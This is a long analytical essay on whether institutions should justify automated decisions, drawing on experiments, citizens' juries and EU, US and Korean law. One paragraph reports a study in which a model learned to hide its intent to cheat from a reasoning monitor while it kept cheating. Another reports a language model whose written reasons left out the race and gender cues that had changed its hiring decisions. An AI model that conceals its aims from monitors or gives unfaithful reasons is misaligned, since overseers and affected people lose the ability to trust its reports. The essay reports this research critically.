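Individual reasons raised fairness ratings most for automated decisions. When the letters were less specific, people rated human decisions about half a point fairer than automated ones, but individual reasons reduced the gap to about 0.2 points. An agency that plans to automate decisions anyway therefore has good evidence that giving individual reasons will make those decisions seem fairer.

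It is less clear that the participants wanted justifications. "Your chosen centres are full" explains the decision to the mother but doesn't justify it, because it gives no reason why other children got the places or why the city has so few. The general rule comes closer to a justification, because it includes the aim of care close to home, but it raised ratings far less than the individual facts did. Participants may have cared mainly about whether anyone had looked at the case. The ratings support giving people individual statements, but they are weak evidence that defending the rule makes people feel respected.

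More worryingly, the empty sentence about regulations produced almost half the rise that the fullest letter did for human decisions, and in the university case people rated the individual reasons no fairer than the empty sentence. Henning and Langenbach compare it to the "placebic" information in an experiment that Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published in 1978. An experimenter asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", a reason that applies to anyone using a photocopier.

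Software can have the same effect. When Malin Eiband and colleagues had 30 people try a program that recommended meals, empty explanations led to about as much trust as real ones. The study was small and the decision minor, and people may be harder to satisfy when more is at stake. In the photocopier experiment, the empty reason stopped working when the experimenter had 20 pages to copy. With that reason, 24% of people agreed, the same as with no reason, while 42% agreed when she said she was in a rush. In the German experiment, the sentence about regulations helped least in the asylum seeker's case. But the participants were reading about strangers, so the experiment doesn't show how the asylum seeker himself would have reacted.

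Evidence that excuses work better than justifications should also trouble supporters of mandatory justification. In 2003, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt combined the results of 54 samples in which people had received accounts of decisions that affected them. In a justification, the decision-maker accepts responsibility and argues that the decision was right, while in an excuse the decision-maker admits that the result was bad but denies being fully responsible. Both kinds of account made people think decisions fairer and made them less inclined to retaliate, especially after bad news, but excuses had the larger effect.

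An institution that mainly wanted to avoid complaints would therefore do well to say it had no choice, and "the computer decided" is a convenient excuse. A duty to justify decisions rules out that excuse. The people the institution refuses might be less satisfied, but they would have a claim they could dispute. So satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a letter shows respect, if respect requires honest reasons that people can challenge. Babic and colleagues also warn that people become disillusioned when an explanation turns out to be false. An experiment that asks for ratings a minute after people read a letter would miss this.

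### Defending almost any decision

A justification can restrain an institution only if some decisions are hard to justify. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) tested how hard this is for an institution that writes its own justifications and wants to defend itself. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida. COMPAS, a program that informs pretrial detention decisions, had rated each person as likely or unlikely to reoffend.

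They set aside a fifth of these people as test cases and used the rest as public records that anyone could use to check a claim. An acceptable justification had to fit the person, mention no more than two facts, and be statistically significant. The institution might defend a low-risk rating, for example, by pointing out that people with the same charge and the same number of past convictions reoffended less often than average. The institution could not mention race, sex or age, but it could search every combination of facts for one that supported the rating it had already given. With enough combinations, some will look significant by chance, and a defendant who sees only the final one can't tell how many others the institution tried.

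Zhou and Joachims then used this method to justify ratings from four systems. It found an acceptable justification for 91% of the actual COMPAS ratings and 92% of those from an imaginary system that was always right. But it also found one for 88% of the ratings from a system that sorted people by race, and for 83% of ratings assigned at random. In 846 of the 1,235 test cases (68%), it could have justified either rating.

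These were simulations, and a good lawyer would not accept such thin reasons. A defendant could reply that his other circumstances support the opposite decision, or ask why the institution had picked those two facts. But he would need to know which facts the institution had left out, and the letter wouldn't list them. The problem is that the institution can choose a new ground for each person. If it had to name its grounds and their weights before seeing any cases, it would find it much harder to defend a decision it had made for other reasons.

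Comparing many justifications helps only somewhat. For each justification, Zhou and Joachims measured how often all the people it could describe had received the same rating. The average was 67% for the actual ratings, 61% for the racist system, and 49% for the random one. An outsider who saw only the 61% could not tell whether the institution was hiding something or had just simplified its reasons so people could follow them.

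The racist system became obvious only when the researchers wrote rival justifications that could mention race. With justifications of up to three facts, its figure then rose from 62% to 92%, while the figure for the actual ratings barely changed. Anyone with the case records and the results could run this test without any justifications from the institution. On this evidence, an audit checks a dishonest institution better than a right to individual letters does.

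### Reasons from language models

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can write reasons in ordinary prose for any decision, and employers already use them to screen job applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several leading models of the time real résumés with different names. They told the models not to discriminate, and in simple tests the models hardly did. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

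The models' reasons did not reveal this. Karvonen and Marks looked at the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

These reasons fail as justifications, even if Babic and colleagues are right that a justification doesn't have to report what caused a decision. If a model rejects one candidate for lack of experience but invites another whose résumé is identical except for the name, lack of experience can't justify treating them differently. Karvonen and Marks could see this because they had produced both results, but the rejected candidate would need to see the other result to know it.

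In the same experiments, three commercial models showed a racial bias of 6% to 9% when they were given a description of Meta's culture and answered only yes or no. Making them reason in writing before answering removed the bias, but it returned when the researchers asked for only the top 10% of candidates, even though the models still wrote out their reasoning. This suggests that requiring a model to reason first can improve its decisions, but employers can't count on the improvement lasting if the instructions change. Editing the open models' internal representations of race and gender, which didn't depend on their stated reasons, worked more reliably and usually brought the bias below 1%.

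Penalising a model for what it writes can make its reasons less informative. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. When they penalised it for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and kept cheating. Judged by its reasoning alone, the model seemed to have improved more than it had. The researchers therefore advise developers not to put strong pressure on models' written reasoning. A regulator who punished companies for giving embarrassing reasons, without checking their decisions, might cause a similar problem.

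A system can avoid the gap between reasons and decisions by deriving its decisions from the reasons. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A language model working alone would only assert that a patient is eligible or not. In VERDICT, logic software derives the answer from the trial's criteria and records each step. It also lists the assumptions it made, which a doctor can override, and the conditions that would reverse the result. This suits decisions that follow from written criteria, but the record shows only that a patient fails a criterion, so someone still has to justify the criterion itself.

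### Who should write them

Babic and colleagues want people to write justifications, at least for now. They argue that facts about the world can't settle which moral principle to adopt, and that software that learns moral views from people will at best learn what most of them believe. Most people in a society can be wrong, as the long acceptance of slavery shows. Julian Savulescu, one of those colleagues, has defended a different approach with the philosopher Anantharaman Muralidharan, which uses two models. The first makes a recommendation. The second, trained in moral philosophy as well as the relevant subject, produces an argument that the recommendation is right. This argument doesn't have to describe how the first model reached its recommendation.

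They illustrate this with Dave, who has late-stage cancer. His doctor, Susan, thinks chemotherapy is worth its side effects because it could give him a few more years. The first model recommends palliative care instead, partly because of his ethnicity. From an account of how the model worked, Susan would learn only that ethnicity had influenced the recommendation, and she might reject it as prejudiced. The second model's output includes two facts that Susan had but overlooked: chemotherapy would make eating unpleasant, and shared meals are central to Dave's life.

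The example is convincing because Susan knows enough medicine to assess the argument, can ask Dave whether it is true, and is free to ignore it. A claimant who gets a machine-written letter refusing her benefits is in a much weaker position.

Muralidharan and Savulescu use a comparison to answer the possible objection that a system's arguments add nothing because what matters is how often it is right. System A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and argues for its answers. When the two disagree, B's argument may contain decisive evidence that A is wrong in that case. People should then follow B, even though A's accuracy seems to make it the obvious choice.

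This is correct in principle, but it requires the reader to judge arguments very accurately. Suppose both systems make yes-or-no decisions about 1,000 cases and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 206 cases, with A right in 198 and B right in eight. If a reader recognised all eight of B's good arguments but was also convinced by nine or more of its 198 bad ones, she would do worse than someone who always followed A.

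Muralidharan and Savulescu would prefer one system that is both accurate and able to give reasons, but people who read its reasons could still overrule it too often. If a system that is right 99% of the time decides 1,000 cases, it makes about ten mistakes. A reader who caught them all would make the results worse if she also overruled 11 correct decisions. If an argument seems weak, she should usually get a second opinion rather than reverse the decision herself.

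They accept that false arguments could mislead people, but think the risk is manageable because people are better at finding flaws in someone else's reasoning than at producing sound reasoning themselves, and because an argument for a wrong decision must contain a mistake. The second reason is doubtful for the short justifications that people would receive. Zhou and Joachims' justifications consisted of true statements that anyone could check, but were misleading because of what they left out. A safer design would have the second model argue for the opposite decision too. If it could defend a refusal and an approval equally well, the official would know that its argument for the refusal was weak evidence.

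Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss how a bank could abuse their proposal. The bank refuses a loan to Sam, who is Black and has a credit score of 680, and tells him that it requires 720. It generally refuses similar White applicants only if they score 660 or lower. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so the justification Sam receives looks fine by itself. Muralidharan and Savulescu recommend regularly checking the bank's justifications against one another. This would work here because a stated threshold commits the bank to treating everyone below it the same way. Such a check could prove less if the bank gave vaguer reasons.

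Even a sound machine-written argument doesn't settle who is accountable for it. *Follow the Norm* (2026) describes accountability as a relationship in which someone must justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement. A language model can answer questions, but it can't be ordered by a court to pay compensation or be dismissed from a job. An official therefore has to adopt the reasons as their own, and the harder problem is making sure they do more than sign them.

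Nevada plans to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits and expects this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to Frank Pasquale's article for AUSPUBLAW. A referee could read a draft in five minutes but could hardly check it against the hearing transcript. The referee would also see the proposed answer before forming a view, which is the wrong order if Lerner and Tetlock are right. If the draft misstates a fact and the referee signs it, the claimant may be unable to get it corrected, because a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's.

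Australian law sets a stricter standard for some decisions. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider objections to building near a site that Aboriginal women held sacred, but he relied on a summary of them. The judges held that he had to understand the objections himself. An assistant could help find the facts and arguments, but could not assess their worth for him. Pasquale thinks the same should apply when the assistant is a language model. Requiring this for every parking fine would be wasteful, and Pasquale accepts that simple, minor decisions need less. The standard seems a reasonable minimum when a decision would end someone's income. The official could use software to find documents and check dates, then write the central reasons before seeing any draft.

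### A trial in a benefits office

The best evidence so far is that specific reasons make decisions, particularly automated ones, seem fairer to the people who receive them. In laboratories, decision-makers also think more carefully when they know beforehand that an open-minded and well-informed person will question them. There is much less evidence that having to justify individual decisions stops an institution from abusing its power, and the simulations suggest that a dishonest institution could easily supply the justifications.

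A benefits agency could test whether required justifications improve decisions by randomly assigning its officials to three groups. The first would write their reasons before making a decision final, the second would sign reasons drafted by software, and the third would send the agency's usual brief notice. Independent examiners would then decide a random sample of the same claims again, without knowing which group the official was in. If the officials who wrote their own reasons had made fewer mistakes, the requirement would have improved decisions before any claimant complained.

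The examiners' results would also help to distinguish informing people from placating them. Suppose the examiners recheck 1,000 refusals from each group and find that 100 in each were wrong. Among people given the usual notice, appeals come from 20 of the 100 who were wrongly refused and 90 of the 900 who were rightly refused.

| Letter | Appeals by 100 people wrongly refused | Appeals by 900 people rightly refused |
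|---|---|---|
| Usual notice | 20 | 90 |
| Letter that placates | 10 | 45 |
| Letter that informs | 40 | 45 |

Both new letters reduce total appeals, and both might score well in a survey of how fair people found the decision. But the placating letter halves the number of wrongly refused people who appeal, while the informative one doubles it. An agency that counted only appeals would prefer the placating letter, because it leads to 55 appeals rather than 85. To be fair to the people in the trial, the agency would have to correct every mistake the examiners found, and pay what it owed, as soon as the deadline for appeals had passed.

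## What members of the public choose when they are asked

An agency could also ask people what they want to know before it decides what to send them. Several research teams have asked members of the public this sort of question, although nearly always about explanations rather than justifications. Most people say they want to be able to understand important decisions by AI systems, but many choose accuracy instead when understandable decisions would be less accurate, especially in medicine.

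### What people say in surveys

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. The paper calls a system explainable if people can understand, in non-technical terms, how it reaches its decisions. In the first study, participants rated how important explainability was for twenty uses of AI, assuming the software was accurate. On a five-point scale, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures.

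Half of the participants read about software that made the decisions itself, and the other half about software that only advised a person. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. With only 170 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it does not support a rule excusing software from explanations just because a person acts on its advice.

People rated explainability as more important when the stakes were high and when AI was used to allocate something scarce. High stakes and scarcity usually go together, so Nussberger and colleagues separated them in an experiment with 84 people. They described four versions each of five situations, such as hiring staff and choosing standby passengers for a flight. In the vaccine situation, for instance, the flu could be mild or deadly and supplies could be plentiful or very limited. High stakes raised the rated importance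 of explainability by 0.85 points on the five-point scale, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. Scarcity made about the same difference whether the stakes were high or low. Many people therefore seem to share Babic and colleagues' intuition that both matter, although people who see all four versions together may feel they should rate them differently.

Later studies made participants choose between accuracy and explainability. A group of 112 people set a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average, they favoured accuracy, and did so more strongly when the stakes were high or the good was scarce. They were most willing to give up explanations in the cases where other participants had called explanations most important.

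Nussberger and colleagues repeated this with 1,344 people, each of whom saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. People still preferred accuracy, but the effect of scarcity shrank to 0.03 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who read about a scarce good would favour accuracy more strongly than one who read about a plentiful good only about 51% of the time. The effect was no longer statistically significant in a further experiment that did not mention that supplies could vary, so it is too unreliable to base a rule on.

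The general preference for accuracy is firmer, but the slider probably exaggerated it. People had good reason to avoid the end where the system was always wrong, however much they valued explanations, because an explanation of such a system is of little use. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. Answers also varied widely, and in both studies the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral midpoint.

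### Two citizens' juries

In February 2019, two groups of 18 people each spent five days on a similar question, the first in Coventry and the second in Manchester. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and a patient safety research centre commissioned these "citizens' juries". The Jefferson Center, an American organisation that developed the format in the 1970s, helped run them. Unlike survey respondents, the jurors could question expert witnesses and argue with one another before voting.

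The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use, they chose between three imaginary systems (ICO, *Project explAIn*, 2019). System A was 75% accurate and explained its decisions fully, System B was 85% accurate and explained them partially, and System C was 95% accurate and gave no explanation. The table shows their votes (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 2021). The last column shows how many jurors thought it very or fairly important for the person affected to receive an explanation.

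| Decision | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) | 26 |

In the medical cases, jurors wanted quick and correct decisions. They expected better matching to waste fewer kidneys, and one juror said about kidneys, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Another noted that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors made the diagnosis.

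Jurors saw more use for explanations in the other two cases. A rejected applicant could learn how to do better next time, and an offender could find out what to work on. Jurors also worried more about bias, because they thought data on jobs and crime were more subjective than medical data. Some doubted that software could judge whether a person would reoffend.

The criminal justice votes are strong evidence that people value explanations. If each system made 1,000 decisions, System A would get 200 more wrong than System C, but 15 jurors still chose System A. The medical votes are less informative, because someone who would reject 200 extra mistakes might accept two. The recruitment result is less certain because the juries disagreed. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B.

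No juror thought that every AI decision should come with an explanation, and only one wanted software to explain decisions that a person normally would not. Separate juries run by the RSA, a British charity, covered the subjects differently but showed a similar pattern. According to the RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, people worried about a lack of explainability in recruitment, whereas a key worry in healthcare was that software would lack empathy.

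### Why so few jurors wanted kidney decisions explained

Babic and colleagues' view makes kidney allocation one of the clearest cases for mandatory justification, because donated kidneys are scarce and can determine whether someone lives. Yet fewer jurors rejected the unexplained system for kidneys than for any other decision they considered. This was partly because explanations meant a loss of accuracy, but jurors also saw less need for them. Only 13 thought it important for a patient to get an explanation, compared with 24 for a job applicant.

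The jurors may have believed that a kidney decision has a right answer. They gave little weight to accuracy in recruitment because they did not think there was necessarily one best person for a job. With kidneys, they seem to have understood accuracy as finding a match that the patient's body would not reject. One juror called System C the fairest because "it shortlists on organ suitability alone". But a kidney may suit several people on the waiting list, and accuracy can't settle which of them should come first. If jurors were thinking only about the match, they were voting on something like a medical test, and their votes are weak evidence of how they would want kidneys rationed. This reading seems the most plausible because it also explains why they treated kidneys and jobs differently.

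Trust in the institution may have mattered too. Patients can usually assume that NHS doctors want them to recover, but an employer has no similar commitment to an applicant. Babic and colleagues attribute people's trust in medicines largely to the regulators, hospitals and doctors behind them. The jurors still expected a doctor to tell patients the result and answer their questions. If trust explains the votes, the same people might insist on reasons from a hospital that had recently covered up its mistakes.

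Jurors may also have thought that patients could do nothing with an explanation. The ICO quotes the comment that in medicine "the factors are not changeable". This would fit the importance jurors placed on feedback for job applicants, and it resembles Vredenburgh's idea that reasons matter because people can use them. But transplant patients can sometimes use an explanation to correct outdated test results or, as with Britain's liver score, to campaign to change the rule.

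The lottery comparison also describes the winner's position, although most patients on a waiting list lose out each time a kidney becomes available. The ICO concedes that its questions may have encouraged jurors to think about the majority who get correct decisions. Some people from industry who discussed the results with the ICO doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong decision. The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. For the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who have had strokes. For the cases on jobs and crime, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the software rather than be subject to it.

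Nussberger and colleagues asked some people to take the patient's perspective and others to take the perspective of the person responsible for the decision, and found no difference in how much the two groups valued explanations. But participants did not know how the decision would turn out, so this doesn't show what patients want after a decision has gone against them. Researchers could ask new juries to imagine that the same kidney system has just passed them over, or that a private company runs it. If support for System C fell sharply in only one of those versions, that would help to show which reading is right.

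### What the choices left out

Nobody asked the jurors whether the systems' decisions should be justified. A "full explanation" meant that someone could trace the system's reasoning from start to finish, while a "partial" one identified the factors that mattered but not how they mattered. A hospital could use System C and still publish its argument for ranking patients by need and evidence that the system ranks them well. Publishing these would not make the system less accurate, so a juror could vote for System C and, without contradiction, expect the hospital to defend its priorities. The ICO similarly suggests that people who would forgo an explanation might still want to know how somebody had checked that the system was safe.

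Some of what jurors called explanation was closer to justification. They wanted rejected applicants to learn the correct reason for their rejection and employers to prove they were not biased. Data scientists who discussed the juries with the ICO said that an explanation can serve these purposes only if it truthfully justifies the decision, and that a list of causes is not enough.

The conflict with accuracy was also artificial. The organisers knew that an accurate system can sometimes be explainable too, but they wanted to force a choice. The votes therefore do not show that jurors were indifferent to explanations. At least ten of the 13 jurors who thought kidney patients should get an explanation must have voted for the system that gave none. *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* (McGrath, 2021) interprets the juries' findings as ambivalence rather than a clear preference,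 and this overlap supports that interpretation.

People can appear to want the opposite when researchers ask differently. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey of dermatology patients by Haggenmüller and colleagues, who used the patients' choices to estimate how much each feature of a system mattered to them. Explainability accounted for 26.6% of the total weight and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. Of the patients, 41.6% said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached its decisions. Such weights depend on the options offered. Accuracy will matter less to people choosing between systems that are 90% and 95% accurate than to people whose options start at 75%, so the patients and the jurors may not disagree.

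*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should reason more as people do, avoids the conflict with accuracy by telling survey participants that all the systems were equally accurate. One system reasoned in a human way, another hid its reasoning, and a third described its reasoning accurately but reasoned in ways that could feel foreign. In the survey, 86.6% said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like system. This is weak evidence, since a single imagined situation is enough for a yes. A more informative result is that over a quarter considered it essential for a system to decide much as they would with enough time and information, and that people wanted this more when the stakes were high. An accurate description of foreign reasoning would not satisfy them. They seem to want decisions made on grounds they recognise as good, which is part of what a justification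 provides.

### From opinions to a rule

The majority, 33 to three, would excuse hospitals from explaining AI decisions, but these voters are not waiting for a kidney. A legislature can't settle what a hospital owes the patients it passes over by following their vote. If those patients have a claim to reasons, other people can't waive it for them.

Babic and colleagues reject "morality by majority rule" more generally. They have in mind the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million answers from around the world on whom a driverless car should save in a crash. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) note in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that participants preferred to save people of high social status. They argue that policymakers should ignore some preferences, such as a wish to save one's own ethnic group,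 however many people share them.

They also argue against leaving the public out. Moral philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and all or most of their theories rest partly on intuitions, in practice those of a small and unusual group. When people from many cultures share a judgement that nobody can trace to prejudice, that is some evidence for it. A democratic government also has a reason to prefer policies that its citizens support.

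Their solution builds on John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose someone believes that every automated decision about a person calls for reasons, but sees no need for them when a bank briefly locks a card. She has to narrow the principle or change her mind about the card. In the collective version, the judgements come from the public. Policymakers first screen them for bias, misunderstanding and sensitivity to wording. They then check which of the remaining views fit several serious moral theories, and deliberate with experts and members of the public about what policy to adopt. Citizens' juries can contribute before the policymakers begin. Policymakers aim for a policy that people with different moral theories can accept, without deciding which theory is true.

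The supposed effect of scarcity on the preference for accuracy disappeared when the wording changed, so the screening stage would remove it. The jurors' readiness to give up explanations in decisions about kidneys is more robust, since both juries showed it, but it would need testing from the perspective of someone who loses out. People can approve of one thing in general and want another for themselves. In an earlier survey about driverless cars, 76% of people preferred cars that would save the most lives, but participants were keener to buy one that would protect its own passengers.

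Suppose the public still preferred accuracy. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, would approve of the more accurate kidney system if it saved more lives. Contractualists who follow Rawls would probably approve too, since they ask what people would choose if they did not know which patient they would be. Kantians, who emphasise the dignity of each person, might insist that patients who lose out still deserve to be given reasons, and the others would have little ground to object if this took little effort and led to no additional deaths. The policy with the broadest support would then be to use the accurate system and make the hospital defend its ranking publicly. On this approach, the public's preference for accuracy counts heavily against replacing the system with a more explainable one, but does not excuse the hospital from giving reasons.

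Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026), in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare this method with referendums. They argue that a referendum gives everyone a direct vote but produces a coarse result that leaves out people's reasons and conditions. A yes-or-no vote on whether AI decisions need explaining would have missed the jurors' main conclusion, that it depends on the decision. It would also have hidden the mistaken or incomplete assumptions behind some of their votes, which policymakers need to know about in order to correct.

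*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) explores whether citizens' juries could be an alternative to expert-led AI ethics, but experts still shape what a jury considers. The organisers of the 2019 juries chose the accuracy figures, the witnesses and the definition of an explanation, and any of these choices could have changed the votes. A jury would be more independent if its members could reject the options and propose their own, such as an unexplained system with a published justification.

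Collective reflective equilibrium gives experts even more influence, because a small group makes the final recommendation. Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready method for cases where some theories support a popular view and others reject it. Policymakers could also dismiss a view as biased because they dislike it. To guard against this, policymakers should publish the views they set aside, give their reasons, and let the jurors respond before the rule takes effect.

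## Where laws set the threshold

Legislatures and courts have already set rules about which decisions need reasons, although few of those rules came from a process like a citizens' jury. Some cover any decision that affects a person seriously enough, and others cover only listed uses. Canada's federal government makes departments score their systems, English judges decide case by case, and France forbids some automated decisions that officials can't explain. Most of these rules require an explanation, but few require a justification.

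### Significant effects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, bases its threshold on how a decision affects the person. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal consequences for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. Under Article 15, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR doesn't define a significant effect, but its preamble gives two examples: an online loan application that software refuses, and online recruitment with no human involvement.

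Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can try to escape it by having a person make the final click. Two companies can also split the work, as in *SCHUFA*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2023. A German lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation, and it would not have the information to give one.

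The ruling closes that gap but leaves another. If a recruiter reads a score, looks at the CV and then agrees with the score, the decision probably falls outside Article 22, and outsiders can't easily tell how carefully she checked the CV. The experiments Buijsman describes suggest that adding a reviewer may not make decisions more accurate, but doing so can still reduce an organisation's legal duties to the person it rejects.

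In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found her credit too poor. The Court held that she could ask for the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Sending her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed the details were trade secrets, it would have to show them to a court or regulator, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

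That is better than a bare refusal, and the Court connected it to her right to contest the decision. But it only explains the decision. It might tell the customer that a longer credit history would have got her the phone, without telling her why a company should need a long credit history to risk €10 a month. The small sum also suggests that the threshold for a significant effect may be low, although the dispute was about what she should be told.

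Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A June 2026 draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it would let a company claim that automation was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. It would also make it easier to refuse abusive requests for information, such as those made to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation. The member states settled their position in October, and Parliament expects to do so in February, according to Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training,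 weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the two agree, the existing text applies.

### Europe's list

The EU's AI Act instead starts from a list of "high-risk" systems in Annex III, including those that employers use to select applicants, lenders use to assess credit, and public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on these systems, except those used in critical infrastructure. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*.

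Article 86 covers a decision based on a listed system only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so Article 86 would cover the recruiter who reads the CV and agrees with the score. This is its main advantage over the GDPR. Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR or another EU law already provides the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right may therefore have limited practical effect.

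The right to an explanation in Article 86 is formally already in force, but people could reasonably be unsure of this because the European Union postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026.

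Article 86 of the EU AI Act will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in the postponed sections. A rejected job applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists recruitment software. But the amended Article 111 is a stronger obstacle, because it exempts high-risk systems that are in use before the postponed chapter takes effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Almost any system that rejects someone in 2026 would be exempt. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change, so some benefits claimants might have to wait until then for a right to an explanation.

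The exemption covers every copy of a software version, including copies sold later. An employer could buy a recruitment tool in 2029 and owe applicants no explanation under Article 86, as long as the developer first sold that version before December 2027 and has not changed its design. This gives companies a reason not to update old software, even if an update would benefit applicants.

It is also unclear what an explanation must contain. BEUC (2026), which represents consumer groups, thinks it must let people challenge the decision effectively. On that reading, it would not be enough for an employer to tell an applicant that software ranked her and that her experience counted against her. The employer might also have to tell her how much experience the job required, and a court might want to know why it required that much. The phrase "main elements of the decision" could cover a justification,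 but an employer could plausibly argue that it covers only the factors used.

### Credit notices and Colorado's second attempt

American credit law shows how a narrow list of covered decisions can work well without mentioning AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its regulations, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty applies whatever the size of the loan and whether a clerk or a model refused it, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer, and nobody has to argue about whether the refusal had a significant effect.

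The law is a good model for when to require a justification, but it requires too little of the justification itself. Under the official commentary on the regulations, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of telling her that she had lived at her address for too short a time. That gives her a fact to check, which may be enough to catch a mistake, but it doesn't explain why people who move often would be worse risks.

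South Korea has a much broader list. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring, loan screening and eligibility for public services. Operators have to plan how they will explain results and the main criteria behind them, but only as far as is technically feasible. This limit lets operators use useful systems that nobody can fully explain, but it also means a company may have to explain less if it chooses a more opaque model.

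Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. It covers software that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. DLA Piper (2026) describes this list as largely the same as the old law's.

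The duties have changed more than the list. The 2024 law would have required a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision. According to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, the new law requires a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. The notice must also tell people how to find out the system's name and version and the kinds of personal data it used. People can also have a human review the decision. But someone who learns that version 4.2 of a program influenced her rejection still won't know what was wrong with her application unless the description happens to include it.

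Colorado also dropped impact assessments, risk programmes and a duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, as Morrison Foerster (2026) reports. This seems backwards, because a law that relies on individual notices is the kind that most needs someone else to examine the overall pattern of decisions. Such notices would not have revealed the bias in the American health-care algorithm.

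A list of covered systems can leave borderline cases unclear, such as a European transplant service's ranking software. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for health services, and systems for triaging emergency patients. Ranking people who are all eligible for a liver is not clearly either. The software might still be high-risk as a medical device, but Article 86 covers only Annex III systems. Its developers could then face strict rules on testing and design from August 2028, while the patients it ranked could have no right to an explanation under the Act.

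### Canada's questionnaire

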